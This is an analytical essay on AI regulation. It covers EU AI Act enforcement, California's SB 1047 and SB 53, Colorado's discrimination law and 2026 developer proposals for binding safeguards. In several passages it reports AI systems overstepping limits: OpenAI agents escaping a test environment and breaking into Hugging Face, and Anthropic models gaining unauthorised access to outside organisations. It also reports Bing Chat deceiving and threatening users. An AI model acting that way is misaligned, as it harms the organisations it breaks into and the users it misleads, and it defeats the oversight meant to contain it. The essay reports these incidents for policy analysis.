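The complaint about guidance is stronger for safety testing. Virkkunen said that the Commission sent companies its questions together with instructions on how outside experts should evaluate their models, about a year after the duties began to apply. She also said that evaluation was becoming harder as the models advanced. If so, the critics were right that the tests weren't ready, but waiting might not have helped, because the models were improving while the testers tried to catch up.

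Two incidents in the summer showed how much the Commission depends on what companies tell it. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post.

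*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. According to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since.

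Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She added, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Companies can't report what they don't know, but the duty to report did give the Commission grounds to ask for more information, and Virkkunen said that formal investigations were a possible next step.

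It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that its research exemption excludes testing, while Virkkunen maintains that the rules apply throughout a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage at which the most alarming incidents of 2026 took place, and anyone who wanted to wait could fairly say that a later law would have covered it.

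In another open letter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories asked the leaders of the member states for more enforcement. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they wanted the Commission to move from questions to evaluations and, where necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, such as their test results and computing power use, because the most demanding duties still rest on the companies' own declarations.

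## The case for regulating demonstrated harms first

In effect, the EU put catastrophic risks ahead of discrimination. Many critics of SB 1047 instead wanted lawmakers to act first on harms that AI systems had already caused, such as discrimination, fraud, fake intimate images and injury to people who rely on chatbots, and to wait for better evidence before regulating catastrophic risks. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who wanted a narrower bill on "specific near-term harms".

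This position has advantages over waiting. Victims of an existing harm can testify, officials can see whether a new rule helps them, and lawmakers can fix a rule that doesn't. Even people who worry mainly about catastrophe have a reason to support it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. If fake news weakened trust in health authorities, for instance, people might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper proposes such mechanisms but doesn't estimate how much they matter.

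### Who draws the contrast, and why

Some AI ethics researchers say that talk of extinction diverts attention from documented harms and suits the technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who made this criticism in Scientific American in 2023. Nature made a similar argument that year in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

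Legislators have drawn the same contrast. Lofgren used it against SB 1047, and Representative Sara Jacobs, also from California, used it to promote her own bill. In *The AI Algorithm That Rejected You Answers to No One*, Jacobs calls the existential worries fair but fears that focusing only on them overlooks people whom software has rejected for a job, a flat or a loan. A committee of the UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and noted that there were no early-warning indicators.

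Jacobs wants a new law on present harms. Lofgren wanted to stop a law on future harms, and stopping it did not by itself help anyone a hiring system had rejected. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, compared her objection to rejecting a bill on wildfires because it ignores floods, but the comparison works only if a legislature can deal with both.

### Do the two agendas compete?

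Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets differed in content more than in tone.

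Participants in the experiments rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised the capability rating for existential harms by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised the capability rating for those harms by 0.18 points.

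In one contrary result, from May, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance, and the drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and roughly equal in impact.

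This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, since participants read only five headlines. It is weaker still about legislatures, since a committee can't hold hearings on two issues at once as easily as a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

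Focusing on present harms may even win more public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If they are right, fear of extinction is unlikely to make voters neglect discrimination.

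US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* describes two tracks in recent state laws, one on frontier model safety and the other on particular uses such as chatbots and deepfakes. California and New York have passed laws of both kinds. Connecticut combined both in a single act, which covers chatbots, AI in hiring, and whistleblower protections at frontier developers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

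SB 1047's sponsor, Wiener, had made much the same point about California. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that Congress often bundles proposals on one subject, while California's legislature considers them one by one, so nobody should expect a single bill to cover every risk. He listed nine other AI bills, including one on automated decision tools. About 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still moving forward.

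Wiener added that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other bills. He didn't name them, so his remark isn't evidence against any particular company. But a company that opposed both kinds of bill was objecting to more than the order in which the legislature took them up.

None of this rules out competition, because a count of laws leaves out bills that nobody had time to write. Competition is also more likely in Congress, which by Wiener's account had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from the TikTok ban.

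### Colorado's law on discrimination

If weak evidence were the main obstacle to AI laws, a law against discrimination should have had an easier time than SB 1047. Colorado enacted one in May 2024, covering AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. Companies that used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess each system's effects and tell people when they used one. The sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, argued for acting at once because AI was "evolving faster than we can write and pass policy", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations", Fortune (2024) reported, and asked lawmakers to improve it before it took effect.

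Colorado's AI law never took effect. In August 2025 the legislature delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The following April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Both sides then asked the court to suspend enforcement because the legislature might replace the law, and the court agreed on 27 April. Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

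The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not require impact assessments or a written risk management policy. It also replaces the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination with a statement that Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply. Companies must still give people notice, and someone who receives an adverse decision can correct their data and ask a human to review the decision.

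Opponents wanted still more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties should begin at least twelve months after Colorado publishes its final rules. Failing that, the Chamber asked for a grace period or a staged start. It also requested a cost analysis. The complaint about time is reasonable, since the state issued its interim draft on 6 October, less than three months before the starting date, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). But as in Europe, better evidence of harm wouldn't resolve that complaint.

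Others did dispute the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, as saying there "hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". In the words they quote, he doesn't say how much evidence would be enough. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which language models still expressed subtle biases about groups of people after developers had trained them not to make openly harmful statements. These experiments show that models can be biased, but they don't measure how many people have lost a job because of it.

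Individual cases rarely settle that question either. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* describes Derek Mobley, a qualified applicant whom employers using Workday's software repeatedly rejected, often within hours. He suspects that the software discriminated against him because of his age, race and mental health. A biased system would produce fast rejections, but so would a crude, lawful filter, and an applicant usually can't find out which was used. The assessments that Colorado dropped would have given investigators something to examine.

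A third objection concerns what counts as discrimination. In Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, David Sacks complained that Colorado had outlawed disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. More data could show how often a hiring system rejects older applicants, but not whether the law should forbid that result when it is unintentional.

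Critics of disparate-impact law can still support some rules on hiring software. In *The Future of Disparate Impact*, VerBruggen (2026) argues that the doctrine pressures employers to design their hiring around race. But he wants hiring algorithms to be auditable and would let applicants challenge those that rely on factors unrelated to the job.

Lawmakers have acted faster where they agree on what counts as wrong. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. New York, Oregon and Nebraska are among the states with chatbot laws. Present harms are easier to regulate than future ones when a victim can point to the injury and few people defend the conduct, but discrimination by software often meets neither condition.

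### When is a harm demonstrated?

Rules on present harms also rely on inference. Jacobs's bill, the Sectoral AI Governance Act, would give existing agencies the means to enforce existing laws when AI makes the decision. Among other things, she wants the federal employment agency to be able to make employers check hiring systems for discrimination before using them, which it can't do now. Because a system checked at that stage would not yet have rejected anyone, its harm would still be speculative, though legislators would have sensible grounds for the rule in what other systems had done.

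A test can also demonstrate a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to do harm. Lessig pointed out that SB 1047 was meant to prevent the first mass casualties. A test result is stronger evidence than an argument from trends, but weaker evidence than an injury, because an attacker may lack the equipment or skill to cause the harm. Harm from a model acting with little human oversight was speculative in 2024, but a small instance occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that companies do not report every incident, so legislators may not hear of other instances.

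Regulating demonstrated harms first is hardest to defend when harms are both rare and severe. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. If one flight in ten would fail, nine successes would still happen about 39 percent of the time. The clean record was therefore weak evidence of safety, yet engineers neglected the warnings they had partly because of it. A legislature that accepts only past accidents as evidence would likewise act too late to prevent the first one.

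### Two harms, stage by stage

An app that produces fake nude pictures of real people causes a demonstrated harm. An attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make is a speculative one. A legislator would hold different evidence about them at each stage:

| Stage | Fake nude pictures | AI-assisted biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot yet do it | Fakes that people make with older tools, and steady progress in image models | Attacks without AI, and steady progress in what models know about biology |
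| AI can do it in a test | Convincing pictures of volunteers | Results on single steps, since nobody can safely test a whole attack |
| First victims | People who can show the pictures and perhaps name the app | Possibly thousands of deaths, with an uncertain trail back to the model |
| Many victims | Counts of complaints, and experience from places with a ban | A second attack |

A law against the pictures that is passed after the first people are harmed is too late for them but still in time to protect nearly everyone else. If lawmakers wait until after the biological attack, the law could come too late for most of the people it should have protected.

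Legislators regulating these apps are already at the last stage, and they still face resistance. Minnesota banned the technology from 1 August 2026, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to block the law. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that he relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the free-speech question remains open. xAI has appealed.

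In August 2024 the evidence on biological attacks was somewhere between the first two stages. Wiener's letter quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and said such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. It also cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens. But the two studies that Kapoor and colleagues had cited were reassuring. Given this evidence, a legislator could defend a duty to test each new model much more easily than a ban on releasing it.

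### Organising the law by type of harm

In October 2026, a legal scholar proposed in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that regulation start with the interests AI can threaten and derive legal duties from them, rather than sort harms by date. These interests are privacy, autonomy (which a manipulative system can undermine), equality and safety. The duties would apply across systems and organisations, whereas current laws mostly deal with one technology at a time.

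To introduce the problem, the scholar cites the break-in at Hugging Face and the death by suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used a Character.ai chatbot heavily. Google and Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle his mother's lawsuit. Both cases would come under safety, which includes physical, psychological and security harms, so lawmakers wouldn't have to decide whether AI agents that break into computers are a present problem or a future one.

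They would still have to decide how much evidence each duty needs. Under equality, they would also have to decide whether an unequal result is discrimination if nobody intended it, the question that divided critics and supporters of Colorado's law.

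## The case for rules that produce evidence

A legislature that can't agree on how much evidence it needs before imposing a duty might begin with duties that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They argue that lawmakers should pass process rules on testing, record-keeping and reporting without delay, because the evidence lawmakers would otherwise wait for is biased.

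### Why the existing evidence is biased

Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing chatbot that was sometimes deceptive and even threatened its users. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on the causes, so other developers could learn little from the episode.

Researchers tend to study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but not how a society changes when millions of people use it. Even a well-known test may measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a study of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that were supposed to show how harmless a model was. The study found that many of them mostly reflected how capable the model was. Records of past accidents also leave out any kind of accident that has not happened yet.

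These examples show that evidence is missing, but not that the missing evidence would be alarming. Companies do sometimes publish bad news about their own models, as several did in 2025 about biological weapons. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that outsiders can't tell what evidence they are missing.

Ordinary liability law can make the problem worse. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may use the documents in court. They argue that if every developer had to keep the same records and outsiders could read them, staying silent would no longer be the safe choice, and developers would have a reason to compete on safety. But a duty to write a report does not guarantee that the report is frank, since the same lawyers would presumably review the drafts.

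### Fifteen objectives and a scorecard

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for such rules, none of which assumes that a particular danger is real:

- a government institute that studies risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice;
- nine kinds of documentation from developers, covering registration of their most advanced systems, basic facts about each system, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures;
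- two ways to hold developers to these documents, by giving officials full copies and the public redacted ones, and by letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's;
- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents.

Most of these duties are light. For example, a developer would have to document whether it has a procedure for shutting a system down, but would not have to create one.

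In February 2025 they compared the objectives with the laws, institutes and proposals of seven jurisdictions. Their scorecard for that month gives these totals:

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States (federal) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
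| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The totals count measures that existed on paper, whether or not they had produced any evidence. None of the seven jurisdictions let courts compare developers' documents, which SB 1047 would have allowed, so two predictions about such comparisons remained untested. Chilson had predicted that they would push every developer towards the same methods, while Casper and colleagues expect them to make developers compete to improve.

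### A change of emphasis among academics

Some academics who had urged caution about SB 1047 came to support a similar approach. On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed the bill, Bommasani, Arora and 15 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The group included Li, who opposed the bill, and Stoica, whose name comes first on the open letter against it. They wrote that if policymakers pursued "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

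They did not define "highly committal", and they were more open to process rules than the phrase suggests. They thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help researchers analyse risks, and a registry of capable models might help too. They also wanted a system for reporting harm after release.

In July 2025, all 17 wrote about the subject again in the journal Science, with three new co-authors. This time they wrote less about the evidence that should come before a policy and more about how policy could produce evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Most of these ideas were already in the 2024 statement, so this was mainly a change of emphasis.

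### What counts as evidence

The three new co-authors, Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, had just worked on a report for Newsom. In September 2024 he had asked Li, Cuéllar and Chayes to help California develop an approach to governing generative AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues took no position on any particular bill but said what evidence-based policy should mean.

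They count observed harm as evidence, along with comparisons with earlier technologies, modelling, simulations, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

The nuclear example makes the case look a little stronger than it is, because physicists had a well-tested theory to predict from and AI researchers do not. The California Report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. Its definition helps lawmakers decide which evidence to consider, but not how much they need. The definition does answer NetChoice's complaint that the harms in SB 1047 were only theoretical.

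Bommasani and colleagues illustrated how little outsiders knew with an index that scores major developers on what they publish. In 2024 the average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 percent for the effects of models after release. The California Report therefore recommends public disclosure, independent testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

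Yet much of its newest evidence came from the companies. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". A critic could fairly say that OpenAI disclosed this without a California law compelling it to. But a company that discloses voluntarily can stop whenever the news becomes inconvenient.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

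Better evidence achieves little if lawmakers start a new argument over each result. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible developments, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm. Lawmakers could then adopt if-then rules, which settle in advance what happens if a condition is met.

Suppose one legislator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model will help novices make a dangerous pathogen within three years, and another puts the chance at 60 percent. They are unlikely to agree on restrictions today. But they might agree that the developer must restrict access to the model if novices using it do much better on certain laboratory tasks than novices using a search engine. The first legislator expects this rule to have almost no effect, and so has little reason to oppose it even though the second expects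 it to be needed.

Both legislators have to trust the test. If its results are often unclear, they must also decide what happens when a result is unclear, which can revive their original disagreement. Anthropic settled this question for itself in May 2025, when it added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. The first legislator might not want that approach in a law, since a developer can rarely prove that a danger is absent.

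The blueprint does not seem to have been easy to write. Casper and colleagues complained that the statement's milestones, including this one, were so vague that it was unclear what achieving them would mean. In the Science article ten months later, if-then rules were still a subject for future work.

### Laws designed to produce evidence

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called the new law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

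The bill requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these are risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill sets no particular standard for managing them. Companies can therefore write their own if-then rules, such as one that requires a specific safeguard after a specific test result.

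Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its abilities and intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment, according to O’Melveny. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false and misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025).

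SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down. In July 2025 the bill still required yearly independent audits, and another California State Assembly analysis shows that the bill's drafters meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audits.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a review of the California law, says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in both states. MultiState (2025) described the New York bill as similar to the final SB 53 and thought Governor Kathy Hochul might bring the two closer together before signing it. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law was the first of the three, so it offers the most to examine.

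### What the public has learned so far

The public has learned almost nothing from the incident reports so far. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027, according to ZwillGen, and it will be anonymised and aggregated.

The documents companies publish have been more useful. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would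 not say whether it was investigating.

Outsiders could compare OpenAI's promises with its actions because both documents were public. OpenAI had published a framework before SB 53 existed, but the state can now seek a penalty from a company that fails to meet the law's framework requirements (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The dispute also exposed a weakness in if-then rules that companies write for themselves, since OpenAI and its critics could not agree on what the "if" condition was.

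SB 53 did not cover the most revealing incident of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said that this did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of reportable incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
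- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

Another category concerns a developer's controls, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) says it applies only outside testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test and injured nobody, which probably explains the state's answer. The law also did not cover later incidents involving Anthropic and Meta. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

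The narrow definition follows reasonable advice. In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones, and revising the criteria as officials learned from the reports they received. But officials can't learn from near misses that nobody has to report. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever someone stole a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

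Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" but want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Singer, their lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, so they are not detached judges of the design. Their advisers included Dean Ball, who had made the case for waiting in 2024. He may not have endorsed every conclusion, but his interest makes sense because anyone who plans to wait for a warning needs a way to receive it.

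### Cost, creep and paperwork

Critics object first to the cost of these rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. Those promises make the rules cheaper, but the rules may also reveal less. A law adds most when it makes companies disclose facts they would rather leave out, or keep reporting when competition gives them a reason to stop.

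Disclosure rules also cost the government money. The California Report cites an estimate that a federal agency would need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory reports of cyber incidents. California would need far less because there are few frontier developers, but it would need staff who can judge what those developers send. Disclosure rules may also face free-speech lawsuits like the one xAI brought in Colorado. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", and an estimate of catastrophic risk is arguably neither.

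Some critics fear that light rules will lead to heavy ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democratic society should not be shielded from such information. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to the public knowing more, but it is less convincing if an agency can expand its own powers without new evidence. SB 53 limits that risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general rewrite key definitions, but under the final law a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

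The strongest recent push for heavier rules came from OpenAI, which SB 53 covers. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a "surprising 180". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious about calling it a reversal, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom had complained about fragmented regulation without naming SB 53. The request followed a break-in that SB 53 had not required anyone to report, so it is poor evidence that disclosure rules lead to heavier ones.

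Others worry that the rules will produce uninformative paperwork. Some scholars call this "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that replaces real improvement. The California Report answers that journalists, researchers and civil society groups can use public information to hold companies to account, and that governments should plan how they will act on it.

SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The frameworks are public, but Cal OES, the emergency services office, receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk confidentially. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a security flaw could help an attacker. But if next year's summary contains little more than a count of incidents, legislators will see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not what caused them or which precautions might have worked.

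## The case for binding safeguards before the science settles

A developer can comply with SB 53 and still release a model that nobody has shown to be safe, because the law lets developers set their own safety standards. Some scientists have long wanted the law to require more than disclosure, and in 2026 several developers began asking for this too. Under the strictest version of this view, a company would have to show that a very capable model is acceptably safe before releasing it, or even before training it.

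Immature tests often can't show whether an AI model is safe, so the decision to release it depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. *Freedom First*, an essay from the libertarian group Advocates for Self-Government, places that burden on those who want to restrict AI, who must demonstrate that a restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored. Under that rule, a developer can sell a model when the tests are too poor to settle the question, whereas if the developer bore the burden, the same tests would block the sale.

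### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't require anyone to act. Someone who accepted Principle 15 could still have opposed SB 1047 as too expensive, but not merely because the science was unsettled.

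The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. On a strict reading, the activity cannot begin until its proponent shows that it is safe. Drug approval works roughly this way.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in the journal Science, Bengio, Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and other researchers took a position close to the strong form. They argued that tests can easily miss problems, so governments should not assume a powerful model is safe just because no one has shown it to be dangerous. In their view, the developer should make a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay within acceptable limits, as companies do in aviation. The developer might argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability,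 or that its safeguards would hold if the model had one.

The drawback of such a rule is that it could amount to a ban no legislature knowingly voted for, because there may be nobody who knows how to make a convincing case for any model above a certain level of ability.

SB 1047 required much less. The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that it had no licensing regime. Bengio (2024) defended it in Fortune as a "light touch" first step against foreseeable risks. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court to enforce the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The weak form was therefore enough to justify the bill, even though the bill's most famous supporters held a stronger view.

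### What developers asked for in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to support binding rules after first accepting the argument for waiting. He recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have missed the main dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this problem in its own voluntary policy. With a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance work could go into items that turn out to matter very little. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for this reason, and Anthropic supported transparency laws instead.

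By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here", mainly because Anthropic's Mythos model had shown what AI could do in cybersecurity. In his view, the evidence he was waiting for on cyberattacks has arrived. He expects risks from biological weapons and loss of control to follow, and wants rules for them before there is comparable evidence. He also worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology, which is a drawback of the waiting he had favoured.

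Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a legislative framework for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Within six months of enactment, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who could publicly disagree with them.

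The framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. One limit it suggests would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that the model poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. If a competent evaluator with enough time and access reports that it can't tell whether the model poses such a risk, no listed violation clearly applies, and the model could stay on sale. The developer would have to produce evidence but not prove that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation is a young discipline and that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet.

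OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker safeguard, under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep pace. She also warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal tests exist, leaving neither in force.

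OpenAI's tone was more urgent by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned and wrote that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". He wants developers to be required to demonstrate effective safeguards against models that violate the boundaries people set. That puts a burden of proof on the developer, but only for one kind of safeguard, and he leaves open who would judge the demonstration. He also endorsed SB 813, a California bill to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues praised the bill in an open letter as a "pragmatic approach".

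Congress already had two bipartisan bills from 23 July to consider, which Buie-Moltz (2026) describes in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The FRONTIER Act includes risk management, independent audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down certain powerful systems, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency.

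The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe:

| Proposal | If the evidence is inconclusive | Form of the principle it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer may release, but the state may sue | Weak |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer may release | Weak |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The model stays in use unless officials use emergency powers | Weak |
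| Anthropic's framework | The developer can probably release if the evaluation was sound | Weak, plus a duty to produce evidence |
| Safety case before release | The developer must wait | Strong |

State AI laws have also been relatively mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

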